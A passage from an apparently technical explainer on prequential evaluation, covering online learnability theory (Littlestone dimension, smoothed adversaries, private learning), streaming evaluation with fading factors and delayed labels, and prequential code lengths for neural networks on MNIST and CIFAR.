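The learner chooses f̂ₜ₋₁ before zₜ appears, so its expected loss on zₜ, given the past, is ℓ(Pₜ, f̂ₜ₋₁). The differences between its actual and expected losses therefore have mean zero, and their running total is a martingale, like that of the forecast errors in the calibration theorem. On every sequence, the online regret averaged over the learner's random choices is at most its worst-case value.

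The rival's luck is harder to bound because the class may be large and the rival is chosen in hindsight. It can't exceed the largest gap, over all f in F, between a predictor's average actual loss and its average expected loss. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had shown that the expected size of this largest gap is at most Rₙ(F), for every process. They imagine a second draw from Pₜ on each trial. The two draws have the same distribution, so a fair coin could decide which of them to call the real one. The gap then becomes a sum of loss differences with random signs, and the complexity bounds such sums. The coin's result also affects which history the later trials follow, which is why the complexity is defined using a tree.

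Putting the three parts together gives

online value ≤ Vₙ(F) ≤ online value + Rₙ(F)

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, both terms on the right tend to zero, so the class is prequentially learnable. For the two constants over 100 days, the online value is 0.04 and the complexity is 0.08, so V₁₀₀(F) lies between 0.04 and 0.12.

### The rate, and numerical predictions

The 2009 bounds showed that total online regret for a class of Littlestone dimension d had to be at least of order √(dn), but the best guarantee was larger by a factor of √(ln n). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed the extra factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, and their work shows that Rₙ(F) is at most of order √(d/n).

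By the inequalities above, the prequential value then also shrinks at the rate √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of trials halves the regret, while a class with four times the dimension needs about four times as many trials for the same guarantee. However, Dawid and Tewari's learner must choose its predictors from F. For online learners with this restriction, a table in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) lists a regret bound with extra logarithmic factors, but these don't affect which classes are learnable.

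For numerical predictions between −1 and 1, with absolute error as the loss, the condition depends on a tolerance γ. Each node of the tree now holds an input and a reference value. The tree is shattered if, for every path, some function in the class is at least γ above or at least γ below the reference value at each node, with the path determining which. The sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the greatest depth of a shattered tree. Dawid and Tewari prove that prequential, process and online learnability all hold exactly when this dimension is finite for every γ above zero.

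Their example of a class that is not prequentially learnable is the set of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose total rise and fall is at most a fixed amount V. This class is learnable from independent draws, but it includes functions that stay at one level and then jump to another, and these behave like the cut-off rules for rain.

### Why cut-off rules fail

Let F contain every rule that predicts rain when the pressure is below a cut-off θ, where θ can be any real number. The VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is now infinite. Nature can always choose a pressure halfway between the highest and lowest cut-offs that remain possible, and label the day by tossing a coin. If the cut-off is known to lie between 980 and 1,020 millibars, four days might go as follows:

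| Day | Possible cut-offs before | Pressure | Coin's label | Possible cut-offs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 to 1,020 | 1,000 | Wet | 1,000 to 1,020 |
| 2 | 1,000 to 1,020 | 1,010 | Dry | 1,000 to 1,010 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1,010 | 1,005 | Dry | 1,000 to 1,005 |
| 4 | 1,000 to 1,005 | 1,002.5 | Wet | 1,002.5 to 1,005 |

A cut-off of 1,004 fits all four days. However long nature continues, an interval of possible cut-offs remains, so some rule in F fits every label. The learner can't predict the coin, so on average it is wrong half the time and its expected online regret is 0.5.

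Under this random process, every rule and every learner has an expected loss of 0.5 on each trial, as with the fair-coin weather in the previous section. The prequential regret is therefore zero, so the process doesn't yet show that the class fails the prequential test.

Averaging over the coin tosses solves the problem. The learner makes n/2 mistakes on average over the 2ⁿ possible label sequences, so on at least one of them its expected number of mistakes is at least n/2. If the process produces that sequence with certainty, the conditional laws give probability one to the labels that occur. The rule that fits those labels then has an expected loss of zero, while the learner's is at least 0.5 per trial. This holds for every learner and every n, so Vₙ(F) never falls below 0.5. The same argument applies to any class with infinite Littlestone dimension, with the questioner's tree in place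 of the midpoints. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) records this standard lower bound.

A process learner sees the whole sequence before choosing, so no fixed sequence can defeat it. Dawid and Tewari instead use a random process. They write the cut-off as a very long string of random binary digits and design inputs whose labels each reveal one digit. On each trial, a coin flip determines whether nature stays at its current digit or jumps far ahead to a new one. The possible jump halves in length with every trial, so if nature stays, the remaining jumps combined are too short to reach the digit it would have jumped to.

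The learner never receives information about that digit, but its prediction at the jump still counts because the jump had conditional probability one half. Nature stays with probability one half, the unasked question has weight one half in the expected loss, and the learner's guess is wrong half the time. The expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 on every trial, while the true cut-off has zero loss. Even in hindsight the learner cannot avoid this loss, because the data don't cover everything that might have happened.

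### Where empirical risk minimisation works

If a class is process learnable, ERM learns it. ERM's final function has the smallest actual loss on the data by definition, so we can drop the online regret from the three-part split, which leaves the learner's luck and the rival's luck. The learner's luck no longer averages to zero, because ERM chose its function using the same outcomes. But each part is at most the largest gap between actual and expected loss, so the total expected regret is at most 2Rₙ(F). For the two constants and 100 days, this bound is 0.16.

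ERM can fail when the learner has to predict before each outcome, even if some predictor fits all the data. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many numbered tickets and exactly one winner. Predictor i predicts that ticket i wins and all the others lose. The Littlestone dimension is 1, because once a ticket wins, only one predictor remains. Before each trial, ERM chooses a predictor that fits the data so far, so it predicts that some unseen ticket will win. Nature then presents that ticket, and it loses. ERM is wrong every time, although infinitely many predictors still fit all the results so far.

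A learner that predicts "loses" until a ticket wins would make at most one mistake. But Dawid and Tewari's learner has to choose from the class, which doesn't include "every ticket loses". The learner can still succeed by randomising. With 100 tickets, a learner that picks its predicted winner at random from the tickets that might still win makes about 4.2 mistakes on average if the first 99 tickets presented all lose, because 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 ≈ 4.2.

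Chase and Mehalel proved that this pattern holds in general. When some predictor in the class fits all the labels, a randomising learner restricted to the class can guarantee at most on the order of d ln n mistakes, and for some classes no such learner can guarantee a lower order. The best previous bound contained the sixth power of the logarithm.

Littlestone's learner makes at most d mistakes but has to compare the dimensions of subclasses, which may be very difficult. Dawid and Tewari did not know of any rule as simple as ERM that learns every online-learnable class. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online* (2025) shows that a learner makes on the order of 2ᵈ mistakes on some classes of dimension d if it can access the class only through ERM, by asking for the best-fitting predictors a finite number of times.

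### Limiting what nature can do

A worst case over all processes is arguably too harsh a standard. For the cut-off rules, it requires pressures chosen with unlimited precision and with knowledge of how the learner works. If a barometer instead reads from 980 to 1,020 millibars in steps of 0.1, only 402 cut-off rules give different predictions, and the Littlestone dimension is 8. Standard bounds for finite classes then limit the prequential regret after 10,000 days to about 0.05.

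Another way to limit nature's precision is to add noise. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari introduced smoothed adversaries to online learning in 2011. In the usual version, nature draws each input from a distribution of its choice, which may give no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed base distribution. Nature may still choose any labels. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears.

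Suppose nature chooses a pressure, but noise moves it to a uniformly random point in a band 0.4 millibars wide. Any range of pressures is then at most 100 times as likely as under a uniform distribution over the 40 millibars from 980 to 1,020, so σ is 0.01. After 12 halvings, the interval of possible cut-offs is about 0.01 millibars wide, and the next reading lands inside it with probability at most 2.4 percent. If the reading lands outside, the learner predicts its label correctly.

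*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the resulting guarantee. For a class of VC dimension v, the average online regret is at most about

√(v ln(n/σ) / n)

For cut-off rules with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 trials, the formula gives 0.037. Reducing σ to 0.0001 raises this only to 0.043. A small amount of noise therefore makes the VC dimension sufficient again. According to *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024), smoothed learning is as easy as learning from independent draws when the number of labels is finite, but not always when it is infinite.

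The computation may be much harder, however. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) shows that the running time of learners that access the class through ERM must grow at least roughly as fast as 1/√σ, although regret depends on σ only through log(1/σ).

Much of this work assumed that the learner knows the base distribution, which real forecasters rarely do. Several papers from autumn 2026 drop this assumption. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) describes an efficient learner whose average regret vanishes under an arbitrary unknown base distribution. Its regret depends optimally on n and σ, and exceeds the optimum only by a factor of the square root of the VC dimension. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) studies the same problem for numerical predictions. *Sequential Probability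 Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies it for probability forecasts under log loss, assuming that the labels follow some conditional distribution in the learner's class.

### Which restrictions are enough?

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* establishes exactly how much one must restrict nature. It lets nature draw each input from any distribution in a given family. Cut-off rules are learnable exactly when some base distribution gives the following guarantee: every interval with a small probability under it also has a small probability under every distribution in the family. Ordinary smoothing requires the two probabilities to be proportional, but this condition does not. Only intervals matter, because two cut-off rules disagree only on the pressures between their cut-offs.

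The learner doesn't need to know the family. If some cut-off fits all the data, the learner only has to remember the highest pressure at which it has rained and predict rain at or below that pressure. This rule succeeds under every family for which any learner can succeed. The paper gives a similar result for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

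Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) showed in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* that a family makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable exactly when it satisfies the same condition for all sets of inputs, not only intervals. If the condition fails, nature can hit each of infinitely many separate sets with at least some fixed probability. It can then order these sets like numbers and use them for the midpoint strategy. The condition is therefore necessary even if we require only that the average number of mistakes vanish when some predictor fits all the data. When the condition holds, some learners achieve low regret without knowing the family.

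These guarantees are for online regret. They carry over directly to prequential regret if some predictor in the class fits every label, because the rival's actual loss is then zero and its luck can't add to the regret. Otherwise, we also need a bound on the rival's luck under the restricted processes.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), Steve Hanneke assumes only that some learner could succeed on the process at hand, which he calls the optimist's assumption. He then asks whether a single learner succeeds on all such processes. Success means that the average loss tends to zero, and the labels may follow any function of the inputs, apart from some technical conditions.

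Later work by Blanchard and others found that such a learner exists for online prediction and confirmed the condition that determines which input processes are learnable. A process is learnable if, however we divide the possible inputs into separate sets, the number of different sets that the first n inputs fall into almost surely becomes negligible compared with n. Independent draws meet this condition, but an input that is always a new date does not, because each date can be its own set.

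Hanneke and Wang's *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* applies the idea to restricted classes. It shows that every input process is learnable for cut-off rules. This doesn't contradict the prequential theorem, although it seems to, because here the learner may depend on the process.

The simplest case is a fixed sequence of inputs that the learner knows in advance. Cut-off rules can label 1,000 known pressures in at most 1,001 ways. A learner that predicts the label favoured by most of the remaining labellings eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes. The prequential definition requires one strategy for all processes, but Hanneke and Wang confirm that no single learner succeeds on every process. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) extends the analysis of known processes to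 more than two labels.

Universal learning also allows the time needed to learn to depend on which member of the class is true. Suppose the cut-off must be a positive whole number. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because a questioner can start with a range of any length. But a learner that always uses the smallest cut-off consistent with the data makes at most 49 mistakes if the true cut-off is 50, and its average loss tends to zero for every cut-off. The class still isn't prequentially learnable, because for any n, nature can choose a cut-off large enough that the learner has to guess on all n trials.

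The same reasoning works for any class whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If member n fits all the data, a learner who always predicts with the lowest-numbered member that still fits makes at most n − 1 mistakes. This is Putnam's preferred method applied to a fixed list of hypotheses. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) studies guarantees of this kind, in which the number of errors may depend on which hypothesis is true. They suit someone who expects to learn eventually, but they don't show how many trials that will take.

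### Open questions about probability and privacy

Dawid and Tewari listed several open problems, including one about rates. The rate is now known to be √(d/n), apart from possible logarithmic factors for learners restricted to the class.

They also wanted results that hold with high probability, not just on average, and most of the tools for this exist. A standard martingale inequality shows that after 10,000 trials, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the learner's luck adds more than 0.015 to the regret. For the rival's luck, *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows that sequential Rademacher complexity is also the right measure for high-probability bounds. *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) uses bounds of this kind, which hold for any process, to learn models of interacting variables. The learner's online regret must also be low with high probability,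 not just on average over its random choices.

The third question concerned privacy. A learner is differentially private if changing one example in the data hardly changes the probability of any result, which protects people whose medical records, for instance, are among the examples. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proved that the number of independently drawn examples a private learner needs grows with the Littlestone dimension, though extremely slowly, and that no finite number is enough if the dimension is infinite. Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020, so private learning from independent draws is possible for exactly the classes that are prequentially learnable. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) improves the converse with a private learner whose requirements grow almost linearly with the dimension.

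Dawid and Tewari asked what happens when the learner must be private and the data come from a general process. *Littlestone Classes are Privately Online Learnable* (2021) answers much of this question. The three-part split applies to private learners too, because the learner's luck averages zero for any learner and the rival's luck doesn't depend on the learner. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a private learner whose online regret vanishes therefore has vanishing prequential regret as well. For other classes of finite VC dimension, private learning requires restrictions on the data. Blanchard and colleagues show that the condition that makes all such classes learnable online also makes them privately learnable.

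## What does prequential evaluation look like in practice?

Machine-learning researchers use prequential evaluation in two main ways. Those who work with data streams, such as card payments or sensor readings, use it to monitor a model that must keep predicting while it learns. Others add up a neural network's log loss during training to measure how much the network compresses the data.

### Test, then train

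The procedure for a data stream is Dawid's forecasting cycle with an explicit training step:

1. An item arrives and the model predicts its label, for example whether a payment is fraudulent.
2. The true label arrives and the evaluator records whether the prediction was wrong.
3. The model trains on the item.

The evaluator needs no separate test set, because each item is new to the model when the model is tested on it. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call prequential evaluation the most common strategy in practice. They add that it gives a more pessimistic estimate than testing the current model on held-out data, because the average includes the model's errors from when it had barely started learning.

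A model with a low error rate can still do worse than a simple rule. If 90 percent of days have the same weather as the day before, always predicting yesterday's weather is right 90 percent of the time, which beats a model that is right 88 percent of the time. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) therefore emphasizes a score that compares the model with such a "no change" rule.

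### Windows and fading factors

Let the error eᵢ be 1 if the prediction for item i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The plain prequential error is the average of all the errors so far. It responds very slowly when the data change, so evaluators often use one of two alternatives.

A sliding window averages only the last w errors. A fading factor α, slightly below 1, shrinks the weight of every old error each time a new one arrives. The evaluator updates two running totals, both starting at zero, and divides the first by the second:

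Sᵢ = eᵢ + αSᵢ₋₁  and  Nᵢ = 1 + αNᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of the first 10,000 items. The source of the data then changes suddenly, and the model is wrong on 40 percent of items from then on. On average, the three estimates would be:

| Items since the change | All items | Last 1,000 items | Fading factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 10.3% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
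| 500 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 40.0% | 29.0% |
| 5,000 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

After the error rate jumps from 10 to 40 percent, the plain average rises by less than three percentage points over the next 1,000 items. It takes 10,000 items to reach 25 percent, the halfway point, while the window takes 500 and the fading factor about 700.

A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. At a steady error rate of 10 percent, the estimate's standard error is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 independent items and 3 points with 100. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives a formula by which the fading factor of 0.999 is about as precise as a window of 2,000 items. The fading factor also needs less memory, because the evaluator stores the two totals instead of the last 1,000 errors.

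An evaluator who knows when a change happened can get a better estimate by restarting it at that point. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses a window of 1,000 items and empties it after each change, so that earlier errors don't affect the new estimate. Outside experiments, the evaluator rarely knows when a change happened and has to detect it from the errors.

The error rate can also rise when the model is no worse than before. Suppose a model misses 20 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest payments. If the share of frauds rises from 1 to 10 percent, the error rate rises from 1.2 to 2.9 percent. Prati and de Faria's detector avoids a false alarm in this case by tracking the two kinds of error separately, with one memory per class. In their experiments, it raised no extra false alarms when only the mix of classes changed, while detectors based on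 the overall error rate did.

But tracking classes separately requires enough cases of each. If 1 percent of payments are frauds and they arrive independently, a window of 200 payments contains no fraud 13 percent of the time, and the share of frauds caught is then undefined. Such windows are much more common when cases arrive in clusters. Prati and de Faria simulated clustered classes that made up about 8 percent of the items. Windows of 60 items contained none of them 58 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if they had arrived independently.

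### Labels that arrive late

A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later, so the evaluator has to queue each prediction until its label arrives. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) scores the prediction the model made when the item arrived, even if other labels have improved the model since. Scoring a newer prediction would give the model credit for information that wasn't available when someone had to approve or block the payment.

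Because of the queue, the evaluator has to match two streams with a time lag between them, which *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes as a computational challenge. One solution is to collect items in a buffer and, once the labels arrive, use the whole batch for testing and retraining. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, calls this "interleaved chunks".

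If the delay is unrelated to the label or the prediction, the error estimate is merely out of date. It becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which labels arrive. Suppose a bank lends to the 800 of 1,000 applicants whom a model expects to repay, and 40 of them default. Of the 200 it refuses, 100 would have repaid. The bank sees 40 errors in 800 loans, or 5 percent. The true error rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14 percent, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

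Prati and de Faria fill the gap with a provisional estimate. They use the labelled cases to convert the model's scores into calibrated probabilities, then count each unlabelled case as a fraction of an error, equal to the probability that the model is wrong about it. Suppose the bank lends to a random 20 of the refused applicants and 10 of them repay. If all the refused applicants have similar scores, each of the other 180 counts as half an error. Adding these 90 provisional errors to the 10 observed ones gives the correct total of 100 for refused applicants. When a label arrives, it replaces the provisional value.

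The method needs those 20 loans, because if the bank never lends to anyone the model rejects, nobody can check the probabilities for such applicants. The estimate is also biased if one kind of label arrives sooner than the other, for instance because customers report fraud within days while a payment counts as honest only after two months without a complaint. In tests on real data, the correction in some settings recovered the share of positive cases caught, but it only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of alarms that were right.

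### Forecasts several steps ahead

The outcome of a week-ahead weather forecast is known only seven days later. The forecaster can train only on examples with known outcomes, so the newest usable one pairs the conditions of a week ago with today's weather.

This rule is easy to break when replaying an old record. A typical data file lists each day's conditions next to the weather seven days later, so a program that trains on yesterday's row uses an outcome that nobody would have known for another six days. An evaluator can prevent this by recording the date each outcome became known and withholding it from the model until then.

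The errors also overlap. Suppose each error is the sum of seven independent daily surprises. The errors of forecasts issued on consecutive days then share six of these surprises, so the average of 364 errors is only about as precise as the average of 52 independent ones. Keeping a separate record for each weekday's forecasts, like Arnold and colleagues' betting accounts, avoids the overlap within each record, but the seven records are still related to one another.

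### Neural networks as codes

A neural network often has millions of adjustable weights and can fit random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether it has learned anything. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) instead measured how much networks compress the labels, using the equivalence between cumulative log loss and code length.

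They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train identical networks on those labels, and Alice uses her network's predictions to encode the next batch. Bob decodes the batch, both retrain, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. Bob's network must be the same as Alice's, so they agree in advance on the training procedure and the seed for any random numbers.

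Alice never sends the weights, yet Bob finishes with both the labels and the trained network. The total code length therefore accounts for learning the network as well as sending the labels. This procedure doesn't compress random labels, because the earlier labels don't help to predict the later ones. Blier and Ollivier also prove that no code is likely to shorten random labels by more than a few bits.

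The tests used two standard image collections: MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Sending a label without compression takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so sending all the CIFAR-10 labels takes 166,000 bits. With prequential coding, the best network needed 45,300 bits, or 0.9 bits per label. A variational code, which in effect sends the weights with limited precision, needed 89,000 bits, even though its training method was designed to minimise code length.

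Early losses raised the network's total. Its predictions beat the uncompressed code after about 1,000 images, but its running total did so only after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total to 34,600 bits by switching between networks as the data accumulated, and to 34,900 by switching between versions of one network that had trained for different lengths of time. They picked the best version for each batch after seeing its labels. That would be cheating in a forecasting record, but a code allows it if Alice tells Bob which version to use, which takes about 43 bits for ten versions and 13 batches.

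### The cost of refitting

An exact calculation would need a newly trained network for every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. For CIFAR-10, that means about 50,000 training runs on an average of 25,000 images each. Blier and Ollivier instead retrained after 10, 20, 40 images and so on up to 40,960. Their 13 training sets contained 81,910 images in total, so with the same number of passes through each set, this takes only about 1.6 times as much computation as training once on all 50,000 images. But the network that encodes the label of image 40,960 has learned from only half of the images before it, so the total code is usually longer than in the exact calculation.

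Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared this approach with continuous training. Their network predicts a small batch of labels, then trains on that batch and again on earlier examples. To revisit the earlier examples without holding the whole dataset in memory, they keep several pointers that move through the old data in order and occasionally jump back to the beginning.

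The table converts their results from nats to bits.

| Method | MNIST (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 199 | 166 |
| Blier and Ollivier, retraining in blocks | 4.1 | 45.3 |
| Blier and Ollivier, with switching | 4.1 | 34.6 |
| Bornschein and colleagues, continuous training | 3.0 | 31.9 |

The CIFAR-10 run took 5.9 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, fewer than the 8.0 × 10¹⁵ of their best conventional training run with the same type of network. Continuous training gave the shortest codes over a wide range of computing budgets, except on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 kinds of object, where retraining from scratch gave shorter codes at the largest budgets. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the cause is a known problem in which a network that starts from old weights generalises less well than one that starts afresh, and they knew of no reliable remedy.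 After the last CIFAR-100 image, one of their continuously trained networks had a test error of 32.0 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the same type of network trained conventionally.

They also give an example in which early losses are useful. They combined three handwritten digits into each picture, in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. After 100,000 pictures, a held-out test showed no clear difference between a network that saw only the red digit and networks that also saw the irrelevant ones. But the red-only network's cumulative loss was about 300 nats lower. Most of that gap arose in the first 2,000 pictures, while the other networks were learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

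### How much has the network learned?

Several papers from 2026 subtract a final loss from the prequential total to separate what the network has learned from what remains unpredictable. They use different final losses.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the trained network's loss on its own training labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected difference is at least the expected length of a description of the trained weights. Across 540 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 or less.

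Some of that correlation is expected. Each prequential loss is measured on images the network has not yet trained on, so subtracting the training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap for smaller training sets. The measure also failed for three badly underfitted networks of the 99 trained on CIFAR-100, because the difference was negative and a description length can't be.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to language models and other networks. When training examples are independent draws, the result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of cells after 48 steps of a fixed updating rule. The area was small under one rule because the loss fell almost at once, and small under another, which produces seemingly random patterns, because the loss never fell.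 Under a third rule the loss kept falling slowly, so the area was large, which suggests there was much to learn.

The paper acknowledges that this estimate isn't rigorous, because both code lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. A stricter method trains a second network on examples generated by the first and counts the information needed to guide it, but it is typically two to ten times slower. The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the strict ones, though the two methods often ranked datasets similarly.

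In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on a particular task. They take the model's total loss over the first pass through the training examples and subtract the final model's loss on the same number of new test examples. If the total loss over 1,000 training examples is 900 bits and the final model loses 0.4 bits per test example, the model has absorbed 900 − 400 = 500 bits. This measure is meant to help distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. It can be negative if training continues until the model gets worse on new data.

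### Order and training settings

The total loss of a neural network depends on the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues note that with randomly shuffled data, this dependence adds noise but doesn't change the expected total. They suggest averaging over several orders, and also using the same order for every model in a comparison, which takes no extra computation.

Shuffling isn't appropriate when the order carries information. Bornschein and colleagues also tested the network on 37 million photographs in the order people took them, with the location as the label. It did best when training mostly repeated recent photographs, rather than repeating old examples almost evenly, which had worked best on shuffled datasets.

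Training settings can matter as much as the choice of network. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments by Bornschein and colleagues, rescaling the weights in a standard way cut the total from 32,400 to 26,400 nats, and adding two other techniques reduced it to 23,300. The total therefore measures a network together with its training procedure, and either may cause a poor result.

Researchers usually choose settings by trying many and reporting the best, which uses knowledge of the outcomes. Correcting for this adds little to the length of a code. Bornschein and colleagues tried 250 random combinations of settings for each method in their main comparison on the smaller datasets. If Alice and Bob had agreed on such a list beforehand, Alice could use 8 bits to tell Bob which combination was best. A forecaster without hindsight could get within 8 bits of the best combination by running all 250 networks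 and taking a Bayesian average of their forecasts, but this takes 250 times as much computation as running one.

A training procedure is harder to account for when people have refined it for years on the same dataset. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete code must also describe the learning algorithm. Nobody can say exactly how much of that description reflects knowledge of the dataset's labels.

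### Leaks from the future

Sequential scoring protects against leakage only if each step uses nothing from later ones. When a network trains in batches, the evaluator must score the entire batch before using any of it to train the network or to calibrate it, which means adjusting how confident its predictions are. Bornschein and colleagues score each batch, then calibrate on it, then train on it. In their ablation experiments, calibration shortened the CIFAR-10 code by about 2 percent and added almost no computation.

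Duplicates are a common source of leakage in conventional testing. Bornschein and colleagues imagine a collection with three copies of every photograph. If a random tenth becomes the test set, about 99 percent of the test photographs have a copy in the training set, so a program that only memorises looks nearly perfect. In a prequential test, the program has to guess whenever a photograph appears for the first time, which happens in a third of all trials.

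This protection comes from counting the whole record. In the last tenth of a shuffled sequence, only about 0.3 percent of the photographs are appearing for the first time, so a sliding window at the end would make the memorising program look nearly perfect again. The protection also fails if the network has already trained on the same examples elsewhere, as can happen when researchers fine-tune a language model on material from its original training data.
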